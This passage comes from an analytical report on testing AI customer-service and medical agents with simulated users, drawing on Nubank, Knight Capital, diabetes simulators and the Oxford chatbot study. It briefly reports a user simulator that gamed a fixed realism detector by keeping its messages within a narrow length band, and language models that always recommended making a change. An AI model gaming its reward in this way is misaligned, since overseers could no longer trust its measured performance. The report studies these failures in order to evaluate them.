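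Another approach bases simulated users on real people. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), RealUserSim has a language model read recorded conversations and write a profile of each user, with demographic details, behavioral instructions and sample messages. The profile then goes into the simulator's prompt. Chen reports that the RealUserSim researchers built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and that simulators without such profiles matched people's style only 6–8% of the time. The researchers also found that the same instruction affected different models very differently. RealUserSim addresses how users communicate but not how they make decisions.

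Developers can also train a model to write the user's side of a conversation, whereas ordinary chat models learn to write the assistant's. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced these "user language models" and reported that they resemble people more closely than assistants told to play the user. This didn't carry over to customer service, where one such model, UserLM-8B, finished in the bottom third of Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

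Its successor is much better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on the user's side of WildChat. They then rewarded it both for conveying everything the user wanted and for being classified as real by a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the simulator had learned to keep its messages within a narrow range of lengths that were always classified as real, and it ended up less natural than a simulator with no reward for naturalness.

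Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveys at least 80% of the goal, ends the conversation properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and passes as human. The new model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid.

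That is a big improvement, but the test is generous because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as human. The strictest detector gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before the reward training. UserLM-2.0 also still does poorly on complicated requests. Its valid share fell from 91% for goals with one part to 13% for goals with seven, while real users stayed above 80% on the longest goals.

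Gul and colleagues trained and tested the model only on chats without tools, so nobody knows yet how well it would simulate a bank customer. The bank could train its own version on its customers' messages, but the model might then repeat their private details in test transcripts.

Researchers disagree about how to measure realism. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares whole sets of real and simulated conversations on eight features, including length, emotion and errors. Gul and colleagues point out that a simulated set can resemble real conversations on average even when every conversation in it is useless. For example, half of the simulated users might sound natural but forget what they wanted, while the other half might remember everything but sound mechanical.

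### When the errors don't cancel

The usual defence of simulation accepts all of this. The bank only wants to know whether the candidate is better than the incumbent, and the simulation-to-reality gap drops out of that comparison as long as it is the same for both versions. Call each version's gap its bias, so that

simulated score = true score + bias

Suppose the agent's real success rate falls from 70% to 66%, while the simulation's overestimate of it grows from 8 percentage points to 14. The simulation then shows an improvement from 78% to 80%. More runs won't correct this error. With about 6,500 simulated conversations per version, the bank would have an 80% chance of finding this false improvement statistically significant.

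To see where unequal biases come from, divide customers into cooperative ones, who answer fully and go along with the agent, and the rest. Let *r* be the share of real customers who are cooperative and *s* the share of simulated ones. If the agent succeeds with a fraction *c* of cooperative customers and *d* of the others, then

true score = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *d*

simulated score = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *d*

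bias = (*s* − *r*) × (*c* − *d*)

Suppose the candidate agent asks for everything it needs in a single message, while the current one asks one question at a time. Cooperative customers like the single message, but customers who reply with three words leave most of its questions unanswered.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Success with cooperative customers | 86% | 94% |
| Success with other customers | 46% | 24% |
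| Real success (60% cooperative) | 70% | 66% |
| Simulated success (80% cooperative) | 78% | 80% |
| Bias | 8 points | 14 points |

Both versions face the same simulated customers, and the simulator represents each type of customer accurately but includes too many easy ones. The biases differ because the candidate's success depends more on the type of customer than the other version's does.

In this case the bank could correct the result by labelling each simulated conversation with its customer type and weighting the two types by their real shares, which gives 70% and 66% again. But the bank would need to know the real shares, and its simulated difficult customers would have to behave like real ones, the type that simulators imitate worst.

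The formula shows two ways for a change to upset the comparison. It can alter *c* − *d*, as here, or it can alter *s* − *r*, by provoking a reaction that simulated customers get wrong. Several kinds of agent change are likely to do one or the other:

- *More persuasion.* If the candidate pitches a product where the incumbent asked a question, Chen's figures suggest that simulated interest will be inflated by about 30 points for the candidate and 1 for the incumbent.
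- *Fewer or bundled questions.* Gul and colleagues found that real users reveal 56% of what they want in their first message, while two prompted models revealed 70–77%. An agent that stops asking follow-up questions loses less in simulation than in real use.
- *More steps.* A simulated customer in τ-bench normally leaves when it has what it came for. A candidate with three extra identity checks will lose some real customers along the way and few simulated ones.
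- *More mistakes that a patient customer can repair.* Simulated customers politely try something else, so an error-prone candidate gets help that real customers wouldn't give it.

Simulated users are much safer to rely on when comparing an agent before and after a change that works the same way for every customer, such as correcting a fee in the agent's instructions.

The bias can also work against the candidate. In the bank's original example, the candidate explains away an unfamiliar payment, and the card stays active if the customer believes the explanation. Simulated customers who are too agreeable would believe it too often, making the candidate look worse than it is.

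An agent developed against a simulator can also overfit to it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey from before the current generation of language models, warned that an overfitted system may do badly with another simulator or with people. Choosing among candidates by their simulated scores has a similar effect. Suppose the bank tries 20 candidates that are equally good in reality, and the biases in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the candidate with the best score will have a bias about 5.6 points above the mean, and the bank will mistake this for quality.

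### Amazon's test of simulated differences

The two τ-bench studies can't show how much the biases differ in practice, because the people in each met only one agent. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) tested predicted differences directly, although for adverts rather than agents. They took 67 past A/B tests of marketing material on a large shopping site. For each test, they gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had been in it, and asked whether each customer would click on the old version and on the new one.

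The simulation predicted the direction of the real result in 70% of the tests. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right in 57% of them. The simulator leaned toward the same prediction, which raised its score without showing that it could tell the tests where the new version did better from those where it did worse. The real results were also so noisy that the tests could hardly show whether a simulator predicted direction well. Hut and Masoero estimate that running the same real test twice would give the same direction only 69% of the time. They conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of any ability to predict direction.

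The simulator did worse on decisions. When the researchers classified each result as launch, harmful or inconclusive, the simulator matched the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The simulated customers reacted far too strongly, so the average error was several times the size of a typical real effect.

Calibration made the simulator's estimates of effect size much more accurate. The researchers ran the simulator on a period before each test, when every customer had seen the current version, and learned how simulated clicks related to real ones. They then used this relationship to correct the results of the simulated test. Across 16 of the tests, the correction cut the squared error about 77-fold, so a typical error became about one-ninth as large (√77 ≈ 8.8).

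This is less helpful for choosing a version than it sounds. Most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error. If each simulated outcome is either a click or no click, the correction only shrinks the difference between the versions and can't change which one is ahead.

The bank would run into the same limit. It knows the incumbent's real success rate, so it can work out that the simulation overstates that rate by 8 points and subtract 8 points from both agents' scores. The simulation would then show success rising from 70% to 72%, when it really falls to 66%. The error remains because the simulation overstates the new agent's success rate by 14 points, and calibrating on the incumbent removes only 8 of them.

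To learn about that difference, a firm needs several pairs of versions that it has both simulated and released. *When AI plays the customer*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam, proposes checking, for each such pair, whether the version that does better in simulation also does better in real conversations. Few firms have published such comparisons, though Nubank has compared simulated and live results for several versions of its card agent. The check also needs more pairs than most firms will have. A simulator that chose at random would pick the better version in at least eight of ten pairs about 5.5% of the time. And if new versions usually beat old ones, always choosing the new version might do as well as the simulator being checked.

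## What has simulation done for agents in finance?

Financial firms were changing automated systems that handle real money long before agents built on language models existed. Trading firms rely on software that decides where to send an order, and how much of it, without human approval. One of the best-documented failures of a software change happened at a trading firm, and EU law now requires firms to test changes to trading software before deploying them.

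### Knight Capital's eighth server

In July 2012 the US firm Knight Capital updated the software that split its customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It wanted its customers to be able to take part in a programme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was opening on 1 August. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated what followed and published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

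The new code was meant to replace a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused Power Peg's switch, so an order with the switch set to "yes" would now call the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few of its eight servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the installation.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. That feature had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the server now kept sending orders after an order was filled. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

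Simulating the new code might well not have revealed this problem, because the code worked and the fault lay in how Knight installed it. A simulation could have revealed it only by using a copy of all eight servers as they were after the installation. The SEC's remedy of having a second person check the installation was much simpler, and could have caught the server Knight had missed. A bank can make the same mistake with an agent if it tests the new version thoroughly but leaves one server running the old instructions with the new tools.

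Installing the code in stages didn't help either, apparently because no order could trigger the fault until the exchange's programme opened. The rollback made things worse because Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which left Power Peg active on those as well. A firm can rehearse a rollback in simulation by running the incumbent with the tools and records as the candidate would have left them.

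Knight also had no control that stopped the orders automatically, even when the account that collected the unexplained trades exceeded its $2 million limit. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

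### Rules for changing a trading algorithm

EU law makes testing a condition of changing a trading algorithm. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must do the following for an algorithm that places orders:

- Before release or any substantial update, it must have clear methods for developing and testing the algorithm, and someone whom senior management has designated must authorise the release.
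- It must test that the algorithm does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. These tests must run in an environment separate from the live one.
- It must check that the algorithm works correctly with the trading venue's own systems.
- It must set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses.
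- It must record every material change, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it.

A firm may use a test environment that a vendor or trading venue supplies, but it keeps full responsibility for the testing. A companion EU rule, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires venues to offer their members a test environment, which can be a simulation that copies the live system as realistically as possible, including disorderly markets. The UK kept the main regulation after leaving the EU, and its version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), remains in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

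Of these duties, the limits would have been most likely to contain Knight's losses. Testing in a separate environment protects the market, but the firm then tests a copy of its software rather than the software it has installed. Market simulations also share a weakness with replay, because recorded prices can't react to what the algorithm does. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and prices moved by more than 10%. A replay of the previous day's prices would not have shown those price moves.

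None of this applies to an agent that answers questions about payment cards, but a bank could easily use the idea of limits for an agent that can spend money. It could cap the replacement cards the agent orders in an hour, or the refunds it pays in a day, and enforce the cap with ordinary code regardless of what the agent decides.

### How Nubank screens a change

The most detailed published account of using simulation on a bank's customer-facing agent comes from Nubank. Alcobaça and colleagues released it in September 2026 and revised it in November. It covers the Card Delivery agent and its successor, Card Management, which handles a wider range of card requests and is now Nubank's busiest chat-support agent in Brazil.

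Nubank's screening algorithm works as follows:

1. The developers state what they expect a change to do, and fix in advance the result that would make the candidate worth testing live.
2. They simulate conversations with the incumbent.
3. They simulate conversations with the candidate, using the same simulator settings.
4. The same graders score both sets. Some graders check standing requirements and others check the effect the developers are hoping for.
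5. If the comparison meets the criterion, the candidate becomes eligible for a live A/B test. If not, the developers revise it and compare it with the same incumbent again.

Setting the criterion first stops a team from searching the results for a measure that happened to improve. This is the best part of the procedure, though Alcobaça and colleagues don't publish the criteria they used for the two changes they deployed.

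Nubank's simulator, Snowglobe, works from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also learn from past conversations. It generates customers, each with a goal and a writing style. The model that plays the customer also generates the responses to the agent's tool calls, following rules meant to keep them consistent. As in OccuBench, these responses don't come from a database.

### Simulated conversations beside real ones

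Alcobaça and colleagues took 8,000 real conversations with four released versions of Card Delivery. They used half to set up the simulators and kept the other half, 1,000 from each version, for testing. Then they simulated 250 conversations with each version and compared them with the real test conversations.

The simulated customers wrote far too much, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers. They also sent a median of six messages per conversation, compared with three for real customers, and a quarter of the simulated conversations reached the limit of eight customer messages.

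Seven Nubank experts then read 100 conversations with the fourth version, half of them simulated, without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 42 of the 50 real ones and 35 of the 50 simulated ones, for a total of 77. Guessing would have got about 50 right.

A firm choosing between versions cares more about whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Five graders checked each conversation for faults such as mishandling a card reissue or giving a long-winded answer. The table shows the average failure rate across the five checks. It includes a simpler simulator, which the researchers built by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer and the tools.

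| Card Delivery version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| Second | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| Third | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| Fourth | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions and ranked five of the six pairs in the right order. The simple simulator ranked two pairs correctly and rated the best version worst. Yet both had the same average error, about 5.7 points. The simple simulator was closer on the first three versions but completely missed the fourth version's improvement.

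The researchers describe the correlation of 0.74 between Snowglobe's scores and the real ones as high, but it is calculated from only four points. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and followed a bell curve, a correlation of at least 0.74 would occur 13% of the time, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. A random ordering would also put at least five of the six pairs in the right order one time in six. The researchers' intervals are much narrower, but they reflect only how the scores would change with other conversations, not with other versions of the agent.

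The size of the differences is even less reliable. Failures actually rose by 2.9 points from the first version to the second, but by 22.5 points in simulation, so the simulator's biases didn't cancel. A developer who saw the simulated result would have been right to suspect the second version, but would have greatly overestimated the problem.

### Four revisions, three of them worse

The simulator's clearest practical use was in developing Card Management. The developers wanted fewer needless transfers to staff, and a grader checked each simulated conversation only for these. The first version made a needless transfer in 22.4% of conversations. Manually revising its instructions and tool rules raised the rate to 34.0%. A version with a different architecture had a rate of 28.8%, which also rose to 34.0% after a manual revision. The developers then returned to the original architecture and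 rewrote the instructions using examples from the simulations, which lowered the rate to 16.0%.

Three of the four revisions therefore made the agent worse by its developers' measure, and no customer encountered them. The evidence for the final improvement is weaker. Alcobaça and colleagues don't state how many conversations these rates come from. If each version had 250, as in the Card Delivery comparison, the 95% interval for the change from 22.4% to 16.0% runs from a rise of half a percentage point to a fall of 13 percentage points. The developers also looked at simulated examples while writing the final instructions, which could make the result look better than it is.

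### Choosing a cheaper-to-inspect model

Nubank then looked for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to replace GPT-5.2 in Card Management. It simulated 29 configurations that differed in the model, how long it reasoned and the numerical precision of its calculations.

Some results would have been hard to guess. With the Nemotron-3-Super model, a little reasoning cut the rate of incomplete conversations from 60.8% to 18.0%, but raised the rate of failures to retrieve needed information from 21.2% to 36.4%. Numerical precision made no detectable difference. To learn which differences were too small to be meaningful, the researchers ran one configuration six times and found that its overall score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The simulation also revealed an installation fault, a missing component for turning the model's text into tool calls, because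 the candidate ran on the faulty setup itself.

The developers chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with reasoning switched on. The table compares its simulated failure rates with GPT-5.2's.

| What the grader checked | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right details from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card only when valid | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving the information needed | 2.4% | 35.2% |
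| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The new model, Qwen3.5, had one serious weakness. It failed to retrieve needed information in about a third of conversations. Averaging the four failure rates would have hidden this and shown only that Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, at 20.9% against 17.2%. The developers found the problem before customers used the model, and they revised the instructions. Alcobaça and colleagues report that the failures fell but not by how much, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness remained when the model went live.

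### What the live tests can show

Both changes did well with real customers. The self-service rate is the share of sessions that customers finish without asking for a person. Satisfaction here means the net promoter score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would discourage others from using it.

| Live A/B test | Self-service rate | Satisfaction |
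|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 points (95% interval 4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Qwen3.5 against the previous model | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The slowest responses also became about 25% faster with Qwen3.5. These gains are large, and the intervals leave little doubt that the new agents did better on self-service. The results provide much less evidence about the effect of simulation. Alcobaça and colleagues credit "simulation-guided iteration" with the rise of 36.69 points, but the test compared two different agents. Card Management handles more kinds of request than Card Delivery, and customers may have liked that. To measure what simulation added, Nubank would have had to run the released agent alongside a Card Management agent developed without simulation.

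Nubank also published no live test of a candidate that the simulator had rejected. Two successes are encouraging, but if the simulator's screening were useless and each candidate had an even chance of beating the old agent, both would win a quarter of the time. Releasing a few rejected candidates with only mild faults to small groups of users would be a stronger test.

The speed claim has a similar problem, because it compares an earlier project with a later one. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days and five versions of Card Management took 22, so development was 4.8 times faster per version. But Card Management started with Card Delivery's instructions and tools, and with a team that had already built one card agent. Simulation very likely saved time, since 100 conversations took less than ten minutes to generate, but there is no way to tell how much of the speedup it explains.

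The researchers work for Nubank and the simulator's maker, so they also had a stake in the result. To their credit, they published the unflattering comparisons, including the experts' success at spotting the simulated conversations.

The self-service rate also has the same weakness as a grader that looks only for needless transfers, because it counts a conversation as a success if the customer leaves happy, even when a stranger has her card and it still works. Nubank's results can't show how often this happens. The researchers also say they didn't test the bank's own systems, including delays, side effects and records that persist between conversations, so they would have missed a fault like Knight's, in old code behind the tools.

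### Effects on the rest of the contact centre

Changing an agent also affects people who never talk to it. If the bank's agent transfers fewer customers to staff, the staff get fewer cases, but probably harder ones. Simulating one conversation at a time doesn't show how the staff's queue changes.

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) simulated whole contact centres and asked language models to predict the effects of changes to them. Each simulated centre is a queue in which calls arrive at random, each call takes a certain time to handle, and callers hang up when the wait exceeds their patience. The researchers fitted the arrivals, handling times and patience to one bank's call records from the first half of 1999. They checked the simulator against that bank's records from the second half of the year and another bank's from 2001 to 2003, then generated 14 fictional banks. At each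 bank, they tested every change on the same simulated calls, so that no change could look better just because it got easier calls. Siddiqui works for the company Afterflow, which keeps the simulator's code private.

Suppose a bank adds a voice agent that resolves 25% of calls, and the calls left for staff take 15% longer because the easy ones have gone. Then

staff workload = (1 − 0.25) × 1.15 = 86% of what it was

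and that is before anyone calls back about a problem the agent didn't solve. A manager who cut staff by a quarter would leave callers waiting. Siddiqui and Perera cite the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service roles. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August.

The ten language models in the study predicted the direction of every effect correctly on average, but all ten overstated the size of three effects. They predicted that a voice agent would raise repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but the simulated rise was 0.10. They predicted that offering to call customers back would cut the average wait by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but the simulated cut was 0.2 seconds. No model explicitly recommended making no change, even for the two banks where no available change was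 reliably worth making. A manager who asks a language model whether to change an agent is therefore likely to get a recommendation to change it.

These "errors" should be interpreted cautiously, though, because the correct answers came from the simulator. Call records from 1999 contain no AI voice agents, so the researchers had to assume how many calls an agent would resolve and how many customers would call again. If those assumptions are wrong, the models may have been closer to the truth than the simulator.

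The researchers also had 12 models forecast 33 real changes at organisations, which they disguised so that the models wouldn't recognise them. The models that forecast well in the simulated banks tended to forecast these changes well too, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). This supports using the simulation to choose a forecasting model, but it doesn't show that the simulated effects are right. Only two of the 33 changes took place at a bank, while 16 concerned software teams adopting AI coding tools.

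### What the UK regulator expects

UK supervisors now ask firms, in general terms, to test AI agents. In October 2026 the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They cover systems that a firm builds, buys or gets as part of another product. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the poor practice included launching automated customer journeys without enough testing and failing to adapt monitoring as systems changed. The FCA also said that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", which suggests that one good test before release won't satisfy it.

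The regulator proposed no new rules, but according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it expects firms to test outcomes for different kinds of customers and in different scenarios. One firm in the case studies used AI to reword its replies to complaints, and tried the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. Simulated customers represent some groups better than others, so a bank that tested only on simulated customers would have a hard time showing that it had met the regulator's expectation.

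Existing duties may matter more than the new examples. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. If a bank's simulations had shown its agent leaving stolen cards active, the bank could hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. A bank that runs simulations is therefore obliged to read the transcripts and act on them.

The FCA also runs two testing schemes. Its Supercharged Sandbox serves firms that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing complements it (FCA, 2025). Retail Banker International (2026) reports that Live Testing trials involve real customers in a controlled live market, so they aren't simulations. Eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, joined the second round, which began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

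### Agents that lend, advise or move money

Card support is a fairly gentle test of an agent. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA is more worried about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The regulated firm remains responsible even when another company supplies the agent.

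Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of the UK firms surveyed had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these figures describe only the firms that took part, and that most come from 105 full responses. The second round of Live Testing includes payments by agents, so its evaluation may provide some of the first public evidence on such payments.

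Nubank's results don't carry over easily to these uses. In card support, a well-built simulator can show by the end of the conversation whether the right card is active. A loan may take years to turn out badly, and whether investment advice was good depends on the customer's life as well as the market. A simulation can show whether the agent asked about income, followed the lending rules and refused a request it should refuse, but not whether the customer will repay.

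Payments are easier to simulate if ordinary code tracks the balances, which Nubank's simulator doesn't do. The bank would also need to test what happens when a confirmation arrives late and the agent retries, since the same £500 might leave the account twice. And it would need to set a firm limit on how much the agent can send without a person's approval.

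## What has simulation done for agents in healthcare?

Diabetes researchers simulated blood sugar well enough for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to accept their simulator in place of some animal experiments. This is the strongest precedent for testing automated medical decisions on simulated people, although nobody can track a patient as exactly as ordinary code can track a bank balance.

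### A simulated body for insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. An "artificial pancreas" automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make the patient lose consciousness the same day.

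Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe the simulator that the universities of Virginia and Padova built to test these algorithms. ("In silico" means on a computer.) It has three parts:

- 300 *virtual patients*, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. Each has different values for the model's 26 free parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver.
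- A *simulated sensor*, which lags behind the blood and makes errors like those of real devices.
- A *simulated pump*, which delivers insulin under the skin, so the insulin takes time to reach the blood.

The virtual body is a set of equations. One of them tracks the glucose in the blood, *G*ₚ:

rate of change of *G*ₚ = *EGP* + *Ra* − *U* − *E* − *k*₁*G*ₚ + *k*₂*G*ₜ

*EGP* is the glucose the liver releases, *Ra* is what arrives from a meal, *U* is what the brain and red blood cells use, and *E* is what the kidneys remove. The last two terms describe the exchange with muscle and other tissue, which holds an amount *G*ₜ of glucose. Insulin cuts the liver's output and makes the tissue use more glucose, so less flows back into the blood.

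The simulated body therefore reacts to the algorithm. A dose lowers glucose, the sensor reports the fall, and the algorithm adjusts its next dose. Replaying a patient's old readings couldn't show this, because those readings reflect the doses the patient actually took.

Developers can also simulate failures that would be too dangerous to test on a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate and empties all 300 units of insulin into the patient. In a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl, a common threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes. In one with low sensitivity, the same drop took more than two hours. An alarm that gave someone an hour to respond would protect only the second patient. Most earlier diabetes simulators predicted only population averages, which would have hidden this difference.

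### What the FDA accepted, and what the trials then showed

Kovatchev and colleagues checked the virtual patients against real ones. The virtual patients reproduced how widely the effect of a dose varies between people, the glucose traces of children in a clinical trial, and the traces of adults whose glucose doctors had deliberately lowered. The researchers also compared the simulated sensor with 56 real sensors and found no significant difference in the errors. This test can't prove that the two sets of errors are the same, but they were similar. About 69% of the real sensors' errors were within 10 mg/dl, compared with about 67% of the simulated ones.

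The FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. In April it allowed a clinical trial based on simulated tests alone. The researchers cautioned that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people, that simulation can't replace clinical trials, and that it was premature to call the simulator FDA-approved.

The acceptance was also limited to what happens after a single meal, according to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). A real person's response to insulin changes from one meal to the next, whereas the virtual patients' parameters stayed fixed. The software can simulate longer periods, and the 2009 paper illustrates an algorithm over three days with three meals a day. But Dalla Man and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2009 paper, say that results for several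 meals would not be realistic.

The team had no reliable data on how the parameters vary among people with type 1 diabetes, so it created the first virtual patients by taking the variation from adults without diabetes and adjusting the averages.

Clinical trials then showed that real patients had low blood glucose much more often than the virtual ones (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014, *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*). An error in this direction is the most dangerous kind, because low glucose is the quickest way for an insulin algorithm to hurt someone. The team's 2013 version made insulin act more strongly when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A later version extended the simulator's valid range from one meal to one day (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018, *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes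 Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*). The simulator also leaves out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, so an algorithm that handles exercise badly could still pass.

The FDA had let the simulator replace animal testing but not human trials, so the algorithms were still tested on patients before they reached ordinary use, and those trials revealed the error. If simulation had replaced the human trials too, the first evidence of the error would have come from patients at home.

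### Simulating a patient who talks

An insulin algorithm receives a glucose reading and returns a dose, and physiology connects the two. A medical chatbot depends on what a patient notices, mentions, believes and then does, and researchers have no equations for that behavior.

Some researchers are instead trying to learn patients' trajectories from data. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that predict how a patient's condition changes over time, including under treatment. They screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most work in the field is still retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical, and they warn that these models can generate patient histories that look plausible but aren't clinically valid. Even an accurate model might predict how an infection will develop but not whether the patient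 will mention her fever.

For conversation, developers therefore use a language model to play the patient. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) describes several designs. In AgentClinic, the model playing the patient is given the symptoms but not the diagnosis. SDBench adds a "gatekeeper", a model that has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers the agent's requests for information. If the agent orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. DiagGym uses a model trained on hospital records to generate test results. MIMIC-CDM has the most cautious design, because it returns only results that doctors recorded.

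These designs mainly cover the patient's physical signs. How the patient talks to the agent is harder to simulate, and one experiment tested that with real people.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

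The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The first two rows of the table are averages across the three models, and the figures for people are the upper limits Bean and colleagues report.

| Who worked through the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
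| The model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A person using the model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers, so people did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

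Some of the failures came from the models. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

### How badly the simulated patients predicted people

The simulated patients made the chatbots look better and barely showed which situations were difficult. The developer of a medical agent could accept inflated results if the simulation still identified those situations. Bean and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real people's choices varied much more.

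The researchers then fitted a line to predict people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. For the right course of action, the slope was 0.33 ± 0.25 with GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 with Command R+. If simulated patients did 30 points better in one scenario than another, people using GPT-4o did about 10 points better. A simulator can exaggerate the differences between scenarios and still rank them correctly, so a slope of a third isn't a serious problem by itself. The wide margins are a bigger problem, because they mean there could be almost no relationship. For naming a relevant condition, all three slopes were close to zero or negative.

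The instructions partly explain this. The researchers adapted a published prompt that told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. The prompt didn't tell it to forget symptoms or dwell on irrelevant ones, as people did. A model also can't discard its medical knowledge on instruction. The simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models did alone, which suggests that, for this question, the simulated conversation removed most of the difficulty of being a patient.

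A developer could make a simulated patient more forgetful, but would need real transcripts to know how forgetful. The simulated patient would also have to misjudge good advice as often as people do, which Bean and colleagues' results suggest matters at least as much. A hospital that only wants to know whether an agent asks about chest pain can end the simulation once the agent has asked, but one that wants to know whether patients will go to the emergency department also has to simulate their decision.

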